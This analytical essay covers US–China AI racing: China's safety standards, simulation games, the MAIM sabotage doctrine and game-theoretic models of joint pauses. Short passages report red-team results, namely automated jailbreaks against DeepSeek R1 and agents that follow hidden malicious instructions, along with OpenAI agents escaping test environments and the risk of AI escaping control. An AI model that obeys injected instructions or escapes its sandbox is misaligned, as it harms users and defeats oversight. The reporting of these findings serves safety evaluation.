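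A technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks that Chinese regulators look for, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and inaccurate medical advice. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. That refusal rate may be enough to keep insults out of a chatbot, but it would be a weak defence against someone determined to build a weapon. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a person who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

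The standard also tells companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it doesn't include a test for any of these. The 2023 rules leave a bigger gap by exempting models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The 2026 American incidents happened during testing and training, so similar incidents in a Chinese lab would largely fall outside these rules, though China's cybersecurity laws would still apply.

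Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. Z.ai had already joined an international pledge in Seoul not to develop models whose severe risks it couldn't control. It is hard to tell how much these promises changed, because few Chinese labs had published safety test results as of 2025.

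Independent tests mostly show weaker safeguards in Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The center is part of a government that competes with China, but the American company Cisco also found serious weaknesses. Its automated attacks, based on 50 harmful requests, got past DeepSeek R1's safeguards every time. They succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, and 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. The gap between the two American models was far larger than the gap between R1 and Llama, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how safe its models are. All these models are now old, and the latest ones would need the same tests to show whether the gap between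 Chinese and American models has narrowed.

Rivalry probably weakened some Chinese rules. A draft from April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final rules only required them to take effective measures to improve the data. Worry about falling behind the United States led regulators to loosen other requirements too, but China's economy was also weak at the time, so rivalry was not the only cause.

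### Forty-three simulated races

Researchers have also watched people race towards advanced AI in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, a team divided its research effort between improving AI and making it safe, and chose up to two policies. Teams could keep their actions secret. If a team deployed the most advanced AI, the facilitator rolled a die to decide whether it was safe.

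Most games had 8 to 12 players, although the five played at Effective Altruism conferences had 20 to 60. The players included people from universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

In the games, companies usually ended up racing. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves until the end. Governments reacted slowly. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement. The games tended to end better when states cooperated or teams paused before reaching AGI. But no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator almost always offered that choice.

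The 43 games weren't independent experiments, so the lack of delays is weaker evidence than it seems. If they had been independent, zero delays would suggest that fewer than about 7% of such teams would delay (using the rule of thumb 3 ÷ 43). But the same three people helped design the game, ran it, decided whether players' actions succeeded and wrote the paper. They designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that this kept happening. They had also filled in record forms for only 17 of the games.

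The choice of players is another problem, because people worried about AI may act out the disaster they expect. Some players seem to have become more careful as the game went on, but caution in the final turn meant giving up the victory they had spent hours pursuing, and nobody would really die if they gambled. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese government in the game usually behaved at least as responsibly as the American one, but because most players were from Europe and North America, this mainly reflects how Westerners imagined it.

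The events of 2026 also differ from the games. Real companies paused training, and OpenAI shelved a release, although they had competitors and much more money at stake than the players did. But none of their models was as powerful as the AI in the game's last turn, so the companies may still behave as the players did when the prize is larger. The games can help find ways a race could go wrong, but they can't show how often it would.

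### How much of the pressure comes from states?

Governments caused most of the competitive pressure in the space race, since they paid for the programmes and set the deadlines. They seem to cause a smaller share of it in AI. Anthropic's new policy allows a rough test, because a clear lead can oblige the company to delay a highly capable model that it can't show to be safe. If every Chinese lab disappeared, Anthropic would still have close American competitors and would probably lack a clear lead. If the American competitors disappeared instead, Anthropic would be six to nine months ahead of China and would have to delay such a model unless it expected a Chinese lab to catch up soon.

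Governments add to the pressure in less direct ways. Protecting a powerful model from foreign spies is expensive. The US government could require every American lab to take the same precautions, so that none would fall behind the others by being careful, but Trump and some of the companies have cited China as a reason not to regulate.

The evidence of state pressure would be much stronger if a government asked a company to cut a safety pause short so that China wouldn't catch up. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of its 2026 pauses mentions such a request.

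## Could the race end in sabotage or war?

The race could end in sabotage or war if a government believed that a rival was about to gain lasting dominance but could still be stopped. As of late 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government is acting as if it believes this. The belief would be dangerous even if it were false. Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

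### Why a country that is losing might attack

The argument has five steps:

1. The first state to control superintelligence gains lasting dominance. It can impose its will on all the others and stop them from catching up.
2. Its rivals know this.
3. One of them expects to lose the race.
4. That rival can still destroy or delay the leader's project, but won't be able to once the project succeeds.
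5. It considers an attack less dangerous than waiting.

Suppose a rival values life as it is now at 100, life under the leader's control at 0 and a nuclear war at −100. It thinks the leader has a 60% chance of gaining dominance, so waiting is worth 40. If an attack would certainly stop the leader's project but carried a 15% risk of nuclear war, attacking would be worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70. Attacking would be the better choice as long as the risk of nuclear war was below 30%. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, that limit would fall to about 18%.

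Governments have sometimes accepted risks this large. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. But governments have also held back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and accepted having two hostile nuclear powers as rivals. However, a rival that could make a country's nuclear weapons useless is more frightening than one that has nuclear weapons of its own.

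### Would the first superintelligence bring lasting dominance?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power and defeated nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could keep pace or interfere early.

A sudden leap is conceivable if AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. America's present lead of six to nine months would then equal five to seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. But a rival that began its own acceleration six to nine months later would still be only six to nine months behind.

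The leader would also have to turn better AI into working weapons before the rival caught up. Suppose it designs a nearly perfect missile defence but needs two years to build it. A rival nine months behind in AI would have 15 months to copy the defence or find a way around it before it was ready. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Slow progress in robotics would make it harder to build these weapons quickly.

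Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a slight lead would be enough for one country to dominate another. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Spies could keep the gap small by stealing the leader's models. As of 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security. Only level five would effectively keep out a top-priority operation by a powerful state. And if AI improved itself too fast for its developers to control, no state would gain dominance.

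Nuclear weapons would be even harder to overcome. AI might help find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down whatever survived a first strike. But suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% probability that at least one survives (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). To cut that to about 10%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each launcher. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but wouldn't risk losing a major city to do so. The calculation doesn't apply to an attack that disabled every launcher at once, for instance through the communications network, because the chances would no longer be independent. This kind of attack is probably the most worrying, even if countermeasures could defeat the others, as Fearon expects.

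A lead of less than a year therefore looks too short to give a country lasting dominance, unless AI progress accelerates enormously and the rival can't copy it. But Rendall and colleagues warn that states could become quick to attack in a crisis even if their fears of a first strike were unjustified.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. They oppose a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect China to attack it before it was finished. They think the threat of such attacks can keep both countries from attempting such a project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

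Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would escalate in steps. It would start by spying on the rival's project, then secretly sabotage it, for example by making a training run produce a disappointing model. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the project, then strike data centres physically, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical strikes probably unnecessary. They argue that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, but that states would have to maintain it deliberately.

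| What MAIM requires | Why | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible progress | Nobody can deter a project they don't know about | Spying, inspections and perhaps AI inspectors that reveal only whether a site complies |
| Vulnerable facilities | A project that nobody can stop has little to fear | Understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences |
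| Clear thresholds | States might otherwise attack data centres that only run consumer services | Agreement on which projects are destabilising |
| Controlled escalation | Sabotage could grow into a wider war | A ladder of responses that both sides know, hacking before physical strikes, and data centres far from cities |

MAIM's punishment is much milder than nuclear retaliation, because a country that bids for AI dominance may lose only the project rather than its cities. Suppose the project costs 100 and dominance is worth 2,000. The project is worth attempting unless sabotage has more than a 95% chance of stopping it, since a 5% chance of 2,000 is worth 100. If dominance were worth only 200, any chance above 50% would be enough to deter the attempt. The threat therefore deters less as the value of dominance rises, unless rivals also threaten something more valuable than the project.

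### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Many critics doubt it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called their April 2025 reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

Sabotage may not delay a rival for long. If a company spreads its computing power evenly over ten sites and an attack destroys one, it loses 10%. When computing power doubles every year, that sets the company back by only about eight weeks (log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.15 years). To set it back a year, the attacker would have to destroy half. *Against racing to AGI* adds that sabotaging data centres wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or companies from designing better chips. Eventually a state might not need a huge data centre to build AI more advanced than today's best.

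Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and they expect it to give states a reason to accept inspections, which could continue when AI needs less computing power. That is a reasonable answer if governments use the delay to reach an agreement. If they don't, each improvement in algorithms will make secret projects easier to hide.

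Another danger is that secret sabotage could stop working, leaving only missiles. AI companies could use their own models to find and repair security flaws, and governments could guard the most important projects. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that nobody can fully protect a project. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. This reply is persuasive about missiles but less so about hacking, because companies can improve software security without building underground. In September 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents could escape from its test environments, which suggests that the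 leading labs are still vulnerable, although OpenAI was looking for such flaws in order to fix them.

Deterrence also depends on both sides understanding it. A government that doesn't believe superintelligence would bring dominance might regard its data centres as ordinary business and an attack on them as unprovoked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe a state that suspects its rival of hiding an advanced project, mistakenly concludes that it is in a particular data centre, and fires missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and clear communication to prevent such mistakes, but rivals would need to set these up before a crisis.

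MAIM could even make AI more dangerous. States might train models to outwit and restrain their rivals, which could encourage the models to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because it would give researchers more time to make AI safe. Nor can Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tell whether it would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than an unrestrained race. They think deterrence deserves most consideration when a catastrophe or a rival's victory looks imminent, although there would then be little time to agree on rules.

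### Why winning could be a disaster

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions, which are the usual reasons given for racing, also make a race likely to end badly.

One argument is that a leader could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it. The leader might hide its progress, but that would be hard because the project needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's models, its lead will disappear, but if they can't, they may attack.

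Even if the leader avoids war, it still has to control the AI it builds. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be disastrous if it acted against its makers' intentions. It would probably have improved very quickly, because slower progress would have let rivals keep up, so its developers would have had little time to work out how to control it. *Against racing to AGI* explains that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Their tests are also much less useful if competition prevents a company from stopping when a model fails.

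The leading country could keep control of its superintelligence and still lose its democracy. Whoever controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman consider this a reason for the United States not to race, if it would be racing to protect democracy. It is a weaker reason for the officials in charge, some of whom might welcome the power.

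The chance of avoiding all three dangers could be low even if none of them is very likely. If the risk is 20% for war, 20% for losing control and 30% for ending up with a dictatorship, the chance of avoiding all three is about 45% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7). These numbers are invented, and Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the risks. Their argument applies mainly to a race for total dominance. A country that wants better military software or a richer economy can pursue either without frightening its rivals nearly as much.

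### Does racing still make sense?

*Against racing to AGI* changes the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in two stages. These are the payoffs to one state, where only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter:

| Outcome | Usual case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting lasting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
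| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). A state with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race if it took the rival's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from this column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant.

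Their case therefore depends on one state's choice affecting the other's. Suppose the rival is 80% likely to hold back if this state does, but only 20% likely if it races. If the payoffs measure amounts of value, restraint is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would have this kind of effect because racing convinces rivals that they must race too. A state can also influence its rival through deterrence and agreements.

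Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma instead. In their example, a state's payoff is 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But they also show how a rational government could choose to race. If the US government sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one with equally bad results if the United States doesn't, it will build its own.

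### How likely is a preventive attack?

Rendall and colleagues warned in October 2026 that a country that starts an AI race could lose it, provoke a war, or help create an AI that escapes human control. Earlier arms races also carried the first two risks, but none threatened to leave all the competitors under the control of what they built.

Some analysts see good reasons to doubt that a government would go to war to stop a rival's AI project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It's hard to imagine either of them risking nuclear war over something that looked like a harmless commercial data centre, though clear evidence that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could change their calculation. Complacency about AI makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments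 less careful about losing control of the technology.

China's limits on H200 imports and its companies' open publication of models also suggest that Beijing doesn't expect American dominance within a few years.

War could also begin without a deliberate attack on an AI project. A race would raise the stakes in the dispute over Taiwan because of the island's chip factories. As armies became more automated, people would have less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union partly automated its own launch decisions with its "dead hand" system. And if one side had secretly hacked the other's forces, both might enter a war expecting to win.

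### Would a large lead prevent a war?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay well ahead, so that it could use part of its lead for safety work and could negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Anthropic makes a similar argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives them some support. In its model, countries are most likely to race when they are nearly level, and a country that is well ahead may prefer to pause.

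But the lagging country in that model can only race or pause. If it can also attack, a larger lead gives the leader time to be careful but also makes the follower more afraid of losing. In the example at the start of this section, if a growing lead raises the chance of dominance from 30% to 60%, the risk of nuclear war that the follower would accept to prevent that dominance doubles from 15% to 30%.

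Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. They say he also assumed that it could then make China accept American safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government, without unacceptable losses. They also see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to make AI safer.

The early nuclear age offers some support for Aschenbrenner's side. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union responded by spying and building its own bomb rather than attacking. But the Soviets could expect to catch up, and the monopoly did not give the United States anything close to complete control. A country trailing in AI might attack if it thought it would never get another chance.

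These facts would help decide who is right:

| Question | A large lead is safer if | A large lead is more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does better AI become military power? | It happens too slowly to frighten the rival, or too quickly for it to react | The rival can see defeat coming and still has time to attack |
| Would the rival's nuclear weapons survive? | The rival is confident that they would | The rival fears losing them |
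| Could sabotage stop the leader? | It would achieve little | It would cause a long delay at little risk |
| Can the leader reassure the rival? | It accepts limits that the rival can check | The rival has to rely on its promises |

Nobody outside the armed forces knows much about how well nuclear weapons could survive an AI-assisted attack. But if a government began to doubt that its own weapons would survive, it would probably change how it deployed them. If China put more missiles on alert or dispersed more of them, and its officials gave American AI as the reason in internal documents, that would be better evidence of growing danger than any speech about winning the race.

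## When would rivals gain by stopping together?

Two rivals would gain by stopping together if each cared more about a lower risk of disaster than about its chance of winning. Each would also need to find out in time if the other secretly started again. Two heads of AI companies have described much the same problem. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

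Three mathematical models from 2026 cover whether stopping is worthwhile, whether rivals can trust each other to stop, and how long a pause could last. Because their numbers are assumptions, the models show which conditions matter but not whether the United States and China meet them.

### Four possible outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, gives each of two countries a choice between racing and pausing. A country that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its superintelligence. A country that pauses takes every precaution and has no such risk, but is less likely to finish first. Four quantities decide what the countries do:

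- The lead, Δ, is how far the front-runner is ahead in capability. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 on the same scale.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both countries. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as far below zero as a safe victory is above it.
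- Uncertainty, σ (the Greek letter sigma), is how much luck affects the result.

Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. A country prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

It prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

The second threshold is higher because a country that pauses alone gives up much of its chance of winning. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges for C:

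| Lead | Both race | Trust dilemma | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

When the countries are level, they face a trust dilemma across a wide range of assumptions about how bad they consider a catastrophe. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can pause and still have a 62% chance of beating a laggard that races, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard then races unless it considers a catastrophe very bad. Building trust wouldn't help, because the laggard already knows that the leader will pause and takes advantage of it.

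A small lead can be worse than none. With a lead of 0.1, the laggard has more to gain from racing than it would if the countries were level, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause alone, so both race at costs of up to 2.8.

Lowering the winner's advantage makes a joint pause easier. For level countries, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Raising uncertainty to σ = 0.2 while keeping W at 1 lowers the second threshold even further, to 2.2, and the first to 0.8, because the race is less decisive. A government is therefore harder to persuade to pause if it is certain that superintelligence is coming and that the better-prepared country will get it.

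The 15% figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys in which 38 to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They also use 15% for the speed a country gains by racing. If both figures were 5%, the thresholds for level countries would be 2.9 and 5.2. A joint pause would then become possible at a higher threshold than with 15%, but certain at a lower one.

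The model also makes pausing look safer than it probably would be. In it, one country always wins the race, even if both pause, and a winner that paused builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. "Pausing" therefore means developing more slowly and solving every safety problem along the way. A real pause might end with some of those problems unsolved.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear would make a joint pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order, and a poll can't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

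### When is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

A simpler model leads to the opposite conclusion about very large dangers. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose to develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first.

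Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. A country then gains 0.3 × 60 = 18 by accelerating. If c is below 18, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is above 18, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

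In this model, both countries may accelerate however large c is, because holding back doesn't protect a country from the harm its rival's haste causes. In Roussel's model, a careful country can prevent a catastrophe by winning, so if a catastrophe would be bad enough, it pauses whatever its rival does. If one careless project would doom everybody, American restraint would be pointless without Chinese restraint, and fear alone could never produce a pause. But one country's restraint would have some value even without its rival's if the more careful project might finish first and make the world safe.

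Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI. If normal development earns more than accelerating, a country that accelerates gives up some of its ordinary returns from AI, and those returns matter more when AGI is far away. Suppose c is 12, so that a country gains a net 6 by accelerating if AGI arrives in the current round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, normal development has to earn at least 0.67 more per round to keep a country from accelerating (0.1 ÷ 0.9 × 6). At a 50% chance, it has to earn at least 6 more. The model keeps this chance fixed, but if the chance rose as AI improved, cooperation would become harder to sustain as AGI approached.

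The countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if either cheats. That makes cooperation easier when AGI is distant, provided they can detect cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Why would either side stop first?

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. The model may also apply to countries. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and ends only when both firms have stopped.

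The result depends on a frozen-rival threshold, the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would make no further progress. Suppose progress raises a firm's profits by 8% a year while its rival stands still. The risk of disaster starts at 2% a year and doubles every two years, so it reaches 8% after four years. Beyond that point, the risk from another year of progress outweighs the profit it adds.

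If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past four years:

1. One firm stops at the threshold.
2. The other sees this and now has a rival that really is frozen.
3. By the definition of the threshold, it wants to stop too.
4. The first firm knew this in advance, so it could stop without fear of falling behind.

The argument depends on a finite threshold. If the risk stayed at 2% while progress kept adding 8%, the firms would never want to stop.

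Stopping together also requires rivals to notice each other's decisions. If a firm stops and nobody notices, it loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. If rivals take long enough to notice, neither wants to stop first, and both may race until there is a disaster, even though each would prefer that both stopped.

Endless racing can persist only if each side is slow to notice that the other has stopped. How slow depends on the danger and the profits. In one of the paper's examples, a side's own progress adds to its profits at a rate of 50% a year, a rival's progress reduces them by 25%, and the risk of a disaster within a year is 63%. If the model's unit of time is a year, noticing a stop must take more than 15 years on average for endless racing to persist. With milder rates of 8% for own progress, 1% for the rival's and 9% for disaster, the limit is two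 and a half years. Inspectors could easily notice a stop sooner than that, which would be enough to prevent endless racing if each side were sure that the other would respond sensibly to what they found.

### When does faster detection make things worse?

This result changes when a firm is unsure about its rival. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be "crazy", meaning it will never stop. For countries, this could represent a leader who believes AI poses no danger, or who cannot control the companies building it.

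The next table uses the paper's more dangerous example and assumes that each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The figures are average payoffs, measured in years of current profit. "Wait and check" means that a firm agrees to stop together but keeps racing, and stops only if it sees that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first counts on a rational rival to stop too once it notices.

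| Average time to notice a stop | Stop together | Wait and check | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If news that a rival has stopped takes four years to arrive, waiting for proof is a bad choice because the danger continues in the meantime. Stopping together is better, so an agreement to stop on a fixed date can work, although both firms may still race. If the news takes only one year, waiting becomes attractive. Each firm then plans to stop second, so the agreement collapses and both race until disaster.

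When news of a stop takes three months to reach a rival, stopping first is better than racing forever because a rational rival would follow quickly. Two rational firms could still have up to a 56% chance of racing forever. In this example, instant detection would only lower that limit to 30%, while more trust that the rival is rational would lower it much further. If each firm thought its rival was as likely to be rational as not, the limit would be less than 0.5% even with three-month detection.

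A treaty that made waiting less attractive could avoid the dangerous middle of the table. Both sides might switch off parts of their programmes in small steps, so that neither risked much before seeing the other act. The model doesn't cover this, because it assumes each side makes a single permanent decision. Countries could also restart their programmes, which would make a mistaken pause less harmful but would also make it harder to rely on a promise to pause.

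### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that either country can break. In its example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge spillovers.

A simplified version shows why the two times differ. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research plus 13% of the remaining gap from copying. In the first month it gains about 16 points, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But as the gap shrinks there is less left to copy, so closing it takes about 12 months.

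During a joint pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the later a country cheats, the faster it progresses. The other country then has less time to detect the cheating and respond before losing its lead. This shrinking warning time limits how long the agreement can last.

Each country also has to prefer keeping the agreement to racing or cheating. In the example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If it cheats and the other side doesn't find out in time, it gets 3.2. If the other side does find out in time, it goes back to racing, and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches about 32% (3.2 − 2.2 × 0.32 ≈ 2.5).

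A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring to reach that 32%. Each country would spend up to 1.5 on monitoring, the amount it gains from cooperating. At the assumed price, that buys enough monitoring only if the warning time is at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
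| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The warning time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and cooperation isn't worthwhile after that. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible through month 31.8, when the planned 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need almost 14 months' warning and never have it, so they don't agree to pause.

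Other changes matter nearly as much:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, up from 50% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

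The last row suggests that China's catching up would make agreement harder. A follower with equal compute would need only 4.4 months to close the same six-month gap, and a pause would no longer be possible. Halving the cost of monitoring would make it possible again, because the countries would then need only 3.4 months' warning.

Gan chose the payoffs and the burden of monitoring for illustration, and nobody has measured either, so these dates are not forecasts. Deterring cheating is also a much weaker goal than preventing it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. That would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

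A very dangerous race can also undermine the agreement. The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the other side would carry it out. When Gan replaces the invented risk figures with those from the scenario, racing from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race. Six months of safety research makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

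In the model, being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. Cheating would be less tempting if only the final winner mattered. In one run, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, yet the leader still reaches the final milestone first.

The benefits of a joint pause also depend on whether the first country to finish can make the other's AI harmless. If it can, a 24-month pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the second country instead carries on with its own dangerous AI, the risk after the pause is 79%. In that case, an agreement to pause would achieve very little unless it also made the second country's programme safer.

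### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group called it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, let AI advance to the level of top human experts by 2035, and then pause for five years.

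Each country would regulate its own companies, but could check what the other country's companies were doing. The agreement would eventually cover every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. It would probably have to include India before India reached the frontier, because foreign companies are building large data centres there that could otherwise be used to evade the rules. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would spread power over AI among more companies and countries.

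Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how the plan would deal with the growth in compute. If the deal collapsed, each side could disable the chips the other had added since signing. The two countries might build kill switches into the chips or put new data centres in third countries. America could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

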